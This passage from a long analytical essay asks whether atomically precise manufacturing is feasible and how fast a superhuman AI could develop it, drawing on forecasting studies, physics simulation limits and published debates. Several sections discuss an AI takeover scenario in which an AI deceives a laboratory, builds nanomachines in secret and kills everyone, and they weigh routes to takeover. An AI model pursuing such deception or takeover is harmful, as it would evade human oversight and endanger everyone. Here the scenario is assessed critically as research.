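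Mestre says he has no proof that Claude drew on his work. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew about the sequences and steered the agents towards them with prepared data. He also argues that answering a narrow question with a dataset that experts had already processed is not an autonomous discovery. Anthropic denies his account, which the New York Times first reported in an article that The Irish Times also ran as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

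These explanations have different implications for forecasting. If the agents found the pattern independently, they completed in 21 hours a search that Anthropic estimates takes an expert weeks or months, and Mestre's earlier work confirms that the pattern is real. If they had his results, or if someone steered them, the episode is weak evidence about what AI can discover. Records of what the agents read and how Anthropic prepared the database could help determine which explanation is correct. It would be harder to tell whether anything from Mestre's files had influenced the model's training.

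By Anthropic's own account, the finding is early. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, said the results are interesting but don't demonstrate gene editing or explain how the system works (Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). The agents finished their search in less than a day, but learning what the enzyme does still requires experiments.

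## How well have technology forecasts held up?

Neither the physics nor the laboratory results give a date for APM, so some forecasters look at how earlier technology predictions turned out. Published estimates of how often such predictions come true vary enormously, and much of the difference comes from who made the predictions and how strictly they were scored.

### Why the scores differ so much

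Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those 11 or more years ahead did, even though the rule gave them a wider window. Forecasters in this sample predicted events too early about as often as too late, which doesn't fit the common belief that technologists always promise things too soon.

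Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found 76% accuracy for predictions that looked much further ahead. They collected 81 predictions about military technology in 2020, made in the 1990s by five authors or projects, including one novelist. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions from 0 to 1, mostly skipping those outside their fields. A technology counted as available if a finished system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally.

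The two rules can give opposite results for the same prediction. For a prediction made in 1995 for 2020, the first rule requires the event to happen between mid-2012 and mid-2027, while the second accepts any date up to 2020. If the technology arrived in 2000, the prediction would fail under the first rule and pass under the second. If it arrived in 2023, the results would be reversed.

Some of the military predictions were also easy. As Kott and Perconti word it, one prediction from a 1996 report was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, and the US Air Force already had such a missile by then. The list also includes predictions that aircraft would and wouldn't carry electromagnetic guns, so one of the two had to be right. The score rises to 81% if every statement graded at least half right counts as a success, and to 89% if a prediction only has to point towards a field where research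 has advanced and is still active. An old prediction of working assemblers might meet that last standard because of the company in Ottawa.

Some predictions are too vague to test. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) gives the example "robotics will become more important", which almost any later event would confirm. Researchers usually discard such predictions before scoring, so their scores cover only forecasters who made specific ones.

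The choice of forecaster matters at least as much. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, explains on his blog Cold Takes that he wanted to assess people who had thought seriously about future technology but weren't famous for having been right. At his request, the research firm Arb scored hundreds of nonfiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Leech (2022) concludes in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky titled his own account *The track record of futurists seems fine*, although there is no agreed benchmark for a "fine" track record.

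The programmer Dan Luu came to a much harsher conclusion the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found accuracy rates of 7% for Ray Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Several others had made predictions too vague to score. An admirer of Kurzweil, citing the same list that Luu used to get 7%, had put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct".

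Luu's sample probably makes futurists in general look worse than they are, because bold predictions help make a futurist well known and are less likely to come true. He picked his better forecasters from memory, which he admits biases the comparison. The one with a perfect record, the economist Bryan Caplan, mostly bets against other people's extreme claims. That is a good way to be right, but a forecaster who always does it will miss every real upheaval.

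A forecast's score also depends on who grades it. Futurist Andy Hines reports on his blog, Hinesight, that he and his colleagues scored about 67% accuracy in his earlier write-ups. He found it sobering to reread Albright (2002), *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, for which a panel rated 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" in 1967. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely.

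### Computers and everything else

Despite their differences, these studies all found that people predict computing better than they predict other technology. In Albright's study, about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, against less than half in every other field. Kott and Perconti found 87% accuracy for forecasts about technologies that gather or process information and 65% for those with physical effects. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate, though they couldn't tell why from their data. Albright suggests that forecasters could extend an existing trend, because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967.

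APM has no such trend, and it is a distant, physical technology. All three features are associated with less reliable forecasts. However, none of the studies gives a separate success rate for technologies that theory allows but nobody has built.

Some of the biggest recent errors in AI forecasting were underestimates. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI scores a year ahead. The best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%, and by 2025 leading models scored above 95%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists in the subject gave it 8.6%. In July 2025, systems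 from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has publicly graded his dated predictions every year since 2018. His forecasts for SpaceX's rockets were more cautious than those of the company's chief executive, but eight years later Brooks found that even his had been too optimistic. The failures of AI sceptics are therefore a good reason to distrust confident claims about what software won't do, but a much weaker reason to expect hardware to arrive early.

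### How often does progress jump?

Forecasters who extend a trend will miss any sudden leap away from it. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the research group AI Impacts looked for such leaps in 38 historical trends, including the height of the tallest building and the speed of crossing the Atlantic.

The study measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. The study called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to stand well outside it.

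They found 14 large, robust jumps in 12 of the trends. Ten events caused them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic cable, eight years later
- the Paris Gun, a long-range German weapon of the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
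- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987

That is about one such jump per trend every thousand years. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate "extremely low" but treats the case of AI as an open question.

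Whether an advance counts as a jump can also depend on how the earlier trend is drawn. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a curve that was already bending sharply upwards. The choice of measure matters too. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years of progress in energy released per kilogram of explosive, but not clearly a jump in energy per dollar. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

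A sudden jump in a record doesn't mean that the technology developed suddenly. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of a fast ocean liner, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes gained speed and range for 16 years without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. When one finally had the range, in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as any ship. This matters for APM because a working nanofactory might well break several records by a similar margin, and it could still come after decades of slow work that hardly anyone had noticed.

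### Fission and fusion

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of how quickly theory can lead to a working device. Hahn and Strassmann found the evidence for fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb six and a half years later, in July 1945. Fusion power is the usual example of slow progress. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy under control within two decades. No experiment got more energy out of the fuel than its lasers delivered to the target until December 2022, when one at the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser energy. The lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, an international test reactor that its partners once hoped to start up in 2016, is now due to begin research in 2034, according to the schedule its managers proposed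 in 2024.

In early 1939, soon after the discovery of fission, teams in Paris and New York found that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron on average, as Szilard's chain reaction required. Physicists therefore had good reason to think a chain reaction could work before anyone had designed a reactor. Researchers had also observed fusion in the laboratory by 1934. But a fusion power station depends on keeping an extremely hot gas together for long enough, and researchers could learn how the gas behaves only by building machines and watching it escape. Each generation of machines revealed new ways for the gas to escape.

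The bomb's designers also had fairly few unknowns to resolve: how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needed, how to produce it, and how to bring it together fast enough. They tried several production methods at once and needed only one to work. But in 1944, plutonium from reactors unexpectedly proved to give off too many stray neutrons for the simplest design, and Los Alamos had to reorganise around a much harder one.

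Funding also affects whether forecasts hold up. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, most of it spent in three years. In 1976, American fusion planners estimated that an all-out effort could produce a demonstration plant by about 1990, and that at the lowest budget they considered there might never be one. Actual spending later fell below that lowest budget, so fusion's missed dates are partly the result of government funding decisions. But money alone isn't enough. The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered bomber, and no aircraft ever flew on nuclear power.

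The usual comparison is also between a bomb and a power station. The first fusion bomb exploded in November 1952, about 20 months after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam described a workable design. A bomb has to work only once, at almost any price, while a power station has to run for years and sell electricity for less than its competitors do.

On most of these points APM looks more like fusion power. Experimenters have now measured a few of the basic reactions, which is roughly where fusion stood in 1934. The nearest equivalent of the neutron count would be the number of working copies a nanofactory could make before it wore out. That number would have to be more than one, and nobody can measure it yet. There are many other unknowns, including most of the reactions, how to reload tools and repair errors, and the whole route from soft machines to hard ones. A nanofactory would also have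 to work reliably and cheaply, like a power station. APM is behind fusion in that fusion researchers have had large experimental machines for decades, but no one has ever spent nearly as much on APM.

### Drexler's dates

Drexler's own forecasts can be scored only roughly, because accounts of his timeline differ. Bayesian Investor's *Drexler’s Nanotech Forecast* (2022) reads *Engines of Creation* as predicting assemblers within 30 years, or by 2016, in which case the forecast has failed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in his review of the book, gave Drexler's estimate as under 50 years, which would mean 2036, still a decade away.

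At a 1992 hearing, Senator Al Gore asked Drexler what to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support that biotechnology had received. Drexler replied that he knew how to calculate the behaviour of molecular machinery but not the progress of a research programme. He then gave his usual answer, that 15 years "would not be surprising" for large-scale applications, which would have meant 2007. His forecast was conditional on the support Gore described, which never came.

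Drexler's worst predictions date from 1995, when he and six other Extropians (a group of technological optimists who met online) estimated when various advances would arrive. *A double feature on the Extropians* introduces a later review of their answers. By one critic's summary, Drexler expected complete assemblers, uploaded minds, a way to revive people frozen after death, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. None of this has happened, and the critic ranks him last of the seven. A defender answered that if it all came true in the next 30 years, Drexler would have been wrong only by a factor of two. This is generous, because it assumes that the predictions will come true.

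Drexler did much better on information technology. *Engines* predicted that a worldwide hypertext system would be available within about ten years. Few people expected this in 1986, but the World Wide Web arrived within that time. His record fits the pattern in the larger studies.

Other people's dates for APM have fared no better. The Nanofactory Collaboration missed its own schedule, and in 2005 Kurzweil named 2025 as the most likely year for advanced nanotechnology to arrive. In one article, the Foresight Institute, which has promoted the field since the 1980s, conceded that it saw no sign that anyone was close to building a machine that could make almost anything, and wondered whether APM always appears to be about 20 years away. Drexler recalls in a later edition of *Engines* that mainstream nanotechnologists projected a trillion-dollar market within ten years. That forecast is hard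 to score because so much depends on which products count as nanotechnology.

### Biases in both directions

Lists of past technologies tend to leave out the failures. The atomic bomb, for example, is far better known than the failed effort to build a nuclear-powered bomber. Such omissions can make the success rate look too high. If engineers eventually built 20 of 100 proposals that theory allowed, and people remember 16 of the successes but only eight of the 80 failures, two-thirds of the proposals they remember will have worked, although the true rate was one in five.

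Successes also look more predictable afterwards than they did at the time. In 1972 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, the students tended to remember giving events they believed had happened a higher chance than they actually had. The atomic bomb also looks more predictable now than it did in 1939, when Niels Bohr, a leading physicist, thought that separating enough uranium would mean turning the whole country into a factory. He was right about the scale of the work but didn't expect anyone to do it.

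These two biases make unbuilt technologies look more promising than they are, but a lack of funding can make them look worse. Bayesian Investor blames Drexler's missed date largely on the absence of a project like Manhattan or Apollo. He guesses that the research might take 10 to 20 years on a typical budget, which is too long for most investors. They would also struggle to keep the profits, because the first assemblers would help others build better ones. If he's right, investors would have stayed away whether or not the machines could work. But some funders may have stayed away because chemists they trusted expected failure, and in that case the lack of money is weak evidence against APM.

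A prediction that APM will exist by a certain year is also a prediction that someone will fund its development. Drexler's missed dates therefore count fully against forecasts of when APM will arrive, but much less against claims about what a determined, well-funded effort could achieve, because nobody has yet made such an effort.

*Futurism's Track Record*, an older essay on LessWrong, suggests that while a technology's feasibility is unsettled, a forecast can also be judged by how informed opinion changes as evidence comes in. In 1955 few leading thinkers apart from John von Neumann and I. J. Good believed that machines could match human intelligence. By 1980, after much progress in computing and neuroscience, many more did. Until very recently, there was little new evidence on APM that could change opinion. The Ottawa results are the first real test, and so far hardly any of the surface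 scientists who doubted Drexler have commented on them in public.

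## Could superhuman AI do in a few years what laboratories have not?

Nearly all of those forecasts assumed that people would do the research. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI does it, thinking far faster and better than any person, so past delays may be a poor guide to how long it would take. The answer depends on how much of the work is thinking and how quickly anyone could do the rest.

### How much can thought get from little data?

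In *That Alien Message*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky argues that people learn far less from their data than they could. He imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to flicker, one per second, and the flickers form a message of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about seven weeks to arrive. By the time a second message comes ten years later, researchers have guessed that the first was a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the second fits that guess. The third lets them improve their theory of how the objects move.

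The senders turn out to be slow and rather dim aliens, and our universe is probably a simulation on their computer. The humans eventually talk their way onto the aliens' internet and read a few physics papers. They persuade someone to mix mail-order molecules, which assemble into the first of several generations of nanomachines. This takes half a billion years for the humans but only three days for the aliens. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

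Information theory does allow this. One bit of data eliminates, on average, at most half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 bits could in principle pick out one possibility from a million. But only an ideal reasoner that tested every computable hypothesis could reach that limit, and it would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence wouldn't come close to that limit.

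The story is a good reason to doubt that human scientists are anywhere near the limit, but a weaker reason to think that experiments are unnecessary. Yudkowsky gives his humans half a billion years, and they learn a great deal from experiments that the aliens have already done. He also assumes that their mail-order machine would work.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gives the opposite view in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that physicists, however clever, would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading everything published so far. The experiments needed to fill the gaps in that research take months or years, he says, because the processes in cells take time. Kelly accepts that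 AI would speed up science but denies that it would produce instant results.

AlphaFold partly supports both men, because it spares biologists many experiments but was trained on the results of half a century of earlier ones. Kelly's point about cells applies less well to APM. When two molecules react, their bonds change in around a trillionth of a second. Experiments on such reactions take days because people have to prepare a surface, cool a microscope and repair its tip, and better equipment could shorten all of these steps.

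Chaos may set another limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which is why detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that no amount of intelligence can overcome this. AI Impacts, which published their work, uses pinball as an example. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error the width of an atom grows to a couple of centimetres, about the size of the disk. Making the first measurement a million times more precise would extend the prediction by fewer than nine bounces.

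AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to stories in which one well-chosen remark from an AI triggers a long chain of events ending with nanofactories. It argues that no intelligence could plan such a chain, but concedes that few people's fears depend on one. A critic in the discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* replies that skilled players can keep scoring anyway. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that people can often control what they can't predict. For example, a double pendulum normally swings chaotically, but a fast vibration will hold it upright.

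These replies are convincing for APM. Drexler designs his machines to be stiff so that random molecular motion won't matter, and chemists get reliable results without tracking individual molecules. Chaos would be a bigger obstacle to an AI whose plan depended on predicting what particular people would do months ahead.

### What a computer can work out about atoms

Titotal, the physicist who reviewed the diamond experiments, made a different argument in 2023. An AI with internet access could look up the laws of physics rather than deduce them from a falling apple, but it would have trouble using them. The Schrödinger equation governs how electrons bind atoms together, and solving it exactly is infeasible for all but the smallest systems.

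The solution, called the wavefunction, assigns a number to every possible arrangement of all the electrons at once. Divide space into a grid with K points in each direction, and one electron has K³ places to be. Two electrons have K³ × K³ arrangements, and N electrons have:

K<sup>3N</sup>

On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, every extra electron makes the list 1,000 times longer. The smallest unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons, so its list would have 10⁸⁴ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Chemists know better methods than a plain grid, but none that avoids this kind of growth for every molecule on an ordinary computer. Quantum computers may eventually avoid it for some problems.

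Physicists usually get around the difficulty with density functional theory (DFT). In 1964 Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy of a set of electrons depends only on their density, which is a single number at each point in space. On the same grid, the density is a list of just 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are. The energy is then a sum of four terms:

E = T + V + H + E<sub>xc</sub>

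T is the kinetic energy that the electrons would have if they didn't interact, V is the energy of their attraction to the nuclei, and H is the energy of the ordinary electrical repulsion within the electron cloud. E<sub>xc</sub> covers everything else, mostly quantum effects that keep electrons apart. An exact formula for it must exist, but nobody knows a usable one, so every practical calculation approximates it.

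The simplest approximation in DFT treats each point in a material as if the electrons around it were spread evenly. It is fast but often badly wrong. Titotal gives the example of the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material can't have, which determines the colour of an LED. The approximation often gives less than half the true value. A slower method called GW is much more accurate, but it was still off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

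More accurate simulations also take much longer to run. By titotal's rough figures, a 128-core computer that needs one minute to simulate 100 electrons with simple DFT would need 100 minutes with GW, a more accurate method. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for DFT and with the fourth power for GW, so simulating 10,000 electrons would take two years with DFT and 19,000 years with GW.

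A designer of molecular tools cares less about band gaps than about which bond will break first. Here too, common versions of DFT are often wrong by 0.1 electronvolts or more. The two competing bonds in the Ottawa team's carbon experiment differed by less than that, so a standard calculation could easily predict that the wrong one would break first.

Since titotal wrote, machine learning has made simulations much faster. A program trained on DFT results can predict the forces on atoms without working out what the electrons do, and can give answers similar to DFT's up to 10,000 times faster. In May 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released more than 100 million DFT calculations for training these programs, covering systems of up to 350 atoms. But the programs reproduce DFT's errors, as titotal had warned, and add some of their own. Bowen Deng and colleagues found that three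 leading models underestimated the forces in unusual arrangements of atoms, because most of their training examples were close to equilibrium. The critical step in mechanosynthesis happens far from equilibrium, when bonds are only partly formed or broken.

Accuracy has also started to improve. In 2025, Microsoft researchers used results from slower, more accurate methods to train Skala, a neural network that calculates the E<sub>xc</sub> term. Its typical error in the energy needed to pull a small molecule apart is about 0.04 electronvolts, roughly the accuracy chemists want. That removes one of titotal's objections for some molecules. But the training data came mainly from small molecules of light elements, so Skala may not be as accurate for a germanium tool pressed against silicon.

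A designer can also pick cases that are easy to predict, which titotal's test of predicting an arbitrary material does not take into account. If a simulation is typically wrong by 0.2 electronvolts, an AI can choose reactions in which the desired product is favored by a full electronvolt, much as Drexler proposed choosing proteins that fold predictably. It could screen millions of candidates roughly and then check the most promising ones more carefully. Titotal describes this kind of screening as one of the main uses of simulation today. Screening could eliminate many experiments, but it also discards every reaction with a narrow margin, and Smalley questioned how many usable reactions there are.

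Simulations also leave out anything that nobody thought to include. Moriarty's group could not have predicted its trouble with tips and diamond surfaces from any calculation of the reaction itself. Titotal gives the example of a labmate called Bob who keeps contaminating the samples.

He divided Yudkowsky's plan into five steps, from fooling the laboratory to killing everyone at once, and asked whether an AI could get each right within a few tries and with almost no experiments. He thought fooling the laboratory would be easy, but saw a more than 99% chance that at least one step was beyond any practical computation. That estimate is for an AI that relies mostly on reasoning. One that ran experiments might still succeed, but it would need more time, make more mistakes and risk being noticed.

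### Kokotajlo and titotal

Later in 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, challenged titotal's review of the diamond work. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't deliver atomically precise manufacturing (APM) in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years.

| Question | Kokotajlo | titotal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is a diamondoid nanofactory possible at all? | about 80% | 0–10% |
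| Is something of the kind possible in any material? | 95% | above 95% |
| Will something of the kind appear? | about 50% (5% that it is diamondoid) | no figure, but not within a year |

Kokotajlo and Titotal agree less than they appear to in the second row, because they had different things in mind. Kokotajlo meant a programmable, general-purpose machine dramatically more impressive than ordinary life. Titotal meant something that copies itself and is more impressive than bacteria and viruses, and said he had no idea how much more impressive it could be. Kokotajlo attributed his remaining 5% to model uncertainty, the chance that the argument behind an estimate is mistaken.

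The disagreement in the first row matters less than it appears to. Titotal reasoned that one unworkable step would ruin the whole diamondoid process, and simulations had already found possible problems of this kind, such as tools that fuse when they touch. Kokotajlo was more optimistic about diamondoid but expected an adequate alternative to arrive first, so he gave only a 5% chance that a diamondoid machine would appear.

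He called his 50% a wild guess. The method he suggested for improving it was to spread one's uncertainty over many orders of magnitude of effort. As an illustration, he gave a 5% chance that ten times the research done so far would be enough, then 5% of the remaining probability to the next factor of ten, and so on. After n factors of ten, the chance of success is:

P = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

Suppose a million AIs could do a million times as much thinking about APM as people have done, but only 1,000 times as many experiments. If thinking is what limits progress, n is 6 and the chance is about 26%. If experiments are what limit it, n is 3 and the chance is 14%. To reach 50%, n would have to be nearly 14. If each factor of ten is given a 10% chance instead, the first two results rise to 47% and 27%. The method doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that reaching Kokotajlo's 50% requires either a higher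 chance per factor of ten than in his illustration or an enormous increase in research.

Kokotajlo and Titotal both thought that if such a machine is possible, a galactic empire of superintelligences could build it given a million years. Kokotajlo saw a million AIs on Earth as the same situation on a smaller scale. Titotal thought the comparison misleading, because an AI on Earth would first have to build its laboratories, and it couldn't use nanotechnology to do so. If it hired people to run the experiments, the work would go at human speed. If it wanted to replace them, people would first have to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the AIs would do the thinking and use people only for manual work, and that with a whole nation's cooperation an automated laboratory might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most.

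They also drew different lessons from history. Kokotajlo said that someone reasoning like titotal in 1600 would have predicted that flying machines were 5,000 years away, because the world economy then took some 600 years to double, compared with about 20 now. Titotal answered that a forecast of "at least 100 years" would have been correct, and that for every invention that changed the world, a hundred promising ideas failed.

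### How many experiments, and how fast?

Some arithmetic shows why the experiments matter so much. Take titotal's guess of 60 years at the current rate, and suppose that 40% of that time, or 24 years, goes on bench work: preparing samples, running tests and fixing equipment. The other 36 years are thinking. If AI makes thinking s times faster and bench work b times faster, the project takes:

36/s + 24/b years

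If a 60-year project consists of 36 years of thinking and 24 years of laboratory work, thinking 1,000 times faster reduces the 36 years to 13 days, but the project still takes about 24 years. If the laboratory work also goes ten times faster, the total falls to about 2.4 years. The laboratory's 40% share of the original time is only an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of bench time | Thought 1,000 times faster | Bench ten times faster as well |
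| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 40% | 24.0 years | 2.4 years |
| 80% | 48.0 years | 4.8 years |

The formula treats thinking and bench work as separate, but better thinking can reduce the number of experiments. An AI that made nine out of ten tests unnecessary would save as much time as one that made bench work ten times faster. The main disagreement between *That Alien Message* and *Thinkism* is over how many experiments are needed. Yudkowsky expects a great mind to need very few, while Kelly expects every mind to need many.

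The time a project takes also depends on how many experiments must wait for earlier results. If a project needs 1,000 one-week tests and each depends on the result of the last, it takes about 19 years. If the same tests can be run in 20 rounds of 50, and enough equipment is available, it takes 20 weeks. An AI could test many candidate reactions at once, but the Ottawa team had to see its first tool fail on bare silicon before it knew what to redesign. Nobody knows how many such rounds it would take to get from four working reactions to a nanofactory.

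### What could speed up the bench?

The simplest way to speed up laboratory work is to buy more equipment. A low-temperature scanning probe microscope costs about a million dollars, so a hundred of them would cost far less than a large AI data centre. But they would still need skilled operators, and they wouldn't speed up experiments that have to be run one after another.

Automation helps most when the procedure is already known. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days and found a mixture that was six times better at making hydrogen from water using light than the one it started with. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where AI plans the recipes and robots bake the powders, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. But people still had to establish what the robots had made. Outside chemists re-examined the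 data and argued that none of the materials was new and that the software had misidentified most of them.

AI has made much faster progress in work that needs no laboratory experiments. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, that its Claude models had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and the share of code written by AI doesn't measure research speed. Software is also an unusually favourable case, because a test can show within seconds that new code fails, and a company can run thousands of tests at once. By contrast, even an automated microscope at Oak Ridge took more than a day to finish one small pattern.

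An AI could also direct human technicians. The trial of novices found little sign that this worked well with beginners and mid-2025 models, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects a lot from the approach once AI is far more capable. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies would design experiments and tell people or robots to carry them out, as a senior scientist does with graduate students.

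Amodei rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add little. Economists ask how much an extra worker adds when land or machinery is scarce, and he thinks people should ask the same about extra intelligence. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. Extra intelligence might similarly add little when data is scarce or experiments are slow. Some systems are also too complex to predict, laws and institutions restrict what anyone may do, and physics limits what is possible. Amodei expects these constraints to limit progress heavily at first, then less as AI finds ways around them, for instance by inventing faster experiments.

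The blog post *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reprints Amodei's prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. His main reason is that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, and that more talent would produce them faster. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

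Amodei has a commercial interest in the prediction, and hindsight makes it easy to believe that a discovery could have come sooner. Still, his argument fits APM in one respect, because turning the microscope around was an ingenious idea that removed an obstacle people had complained about since 2004, and a cleverer researcher might have had it earlier. In other respects APM is in a much worse position to speed up than biology, which has thousands of laboratories and a large industry to supply them. If a tenfold acceleration did apply, titotal's 60 years would become six.

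Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argued in 2025 that AI might expand physical industry as a whole through an "industrial explosion" with three stages. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then build more robot factories, at first doubling their number about once a year. Nanotechnology would come last and might double in days or weeks. David Manheim objected that the tenfold estimate assumes workers' abilities follow a bell curve. He argued that if the best workers are many times better than average, AI could raise output much more by teaching everyone their methods. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe the same three stages and call the last one atomically precise manufacturing.

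Suppose robots also built laboratories, and the capacity for bench work doubled every year from today's level. The 24 years of bench work in the earlier example would then take just over four years, if the robots could do all of it in parallel. If each experiment had to wait for the one before, the extra laboratories wouldn't help.

In Forethought's account, AI develops APM after it already controls a large and very visible industrial economy, whereas in Yudkowsky's, the AI builds nanomachines early and in secret. Kokotajlo made the related point to titotal that if APM took the AIs ten years or more, they would probably have better ways of taking over by then.

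## Where have AI-risk writers been accused of assuming feasibility?

Some readers have accused Yudkowsky of making leaps of faith about nanotechnology in his account of early, secret nanomachines. A participant in one online discussion reported seeing several people on social media reject the whole argument about AI risk largely for this reason. The participant had assumed that "nanotech" stood for whatever a clever AI might invent, and asked Yudkowsky how sure he was that nanotechnology was physically possible. Yudkowsky answered that people basically know it is, from looking at living things, physics and advance design work. He evidently meant nanotechnology literally, so it is fair to criticise his account as a factual claim.

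### The forecasts of 1999 and 2008

By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying publicly that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. That year, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel (not the Garfinkel who criticised Drexler in 1990) questioned whether people should adopt Yudkowsky's estimate on trust. He pointed to earlier predictions by Yudkowsky that he thought were dramatic and overconfident, and mostly did not address the arguments for the estimate.

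The oldest example comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999. He guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He also thought that someone would almost certainly misuse it, so humanity would probably destroy itself unless a superintelligence came first. Garfinkel understands this to have been much of the reason for founding what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

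In 1999, Yudkowsky expected people to develop nanotechnology in about ten years. He remembered a graph on which the smallest thing engineers could manipulate shrank to the size of an atom in about 2035, but he set it aside because experimenters had since spelled "IBM" in xenon atoms and had begun forming bonds with atomic probes. He added that 100K of information from the future could specify a protein that would build a device that would give the world nanotechnology overnight. He thought the main thing missing was a design. He makes a similar assumption in his current scenario, where an AI supplies the design, so the failed forecast is more relevant than an ordinary wrong date would be. It still doesn't refute his current claim, because that claim is about a superintelligence rather than human engineers.

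Yudkowsky stayed optimistic for at least a couple of years. *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set 2010 as the target for building a smarter-than-human AI and called 2005 preferable. In early 2001, he wrote in an email that nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected.

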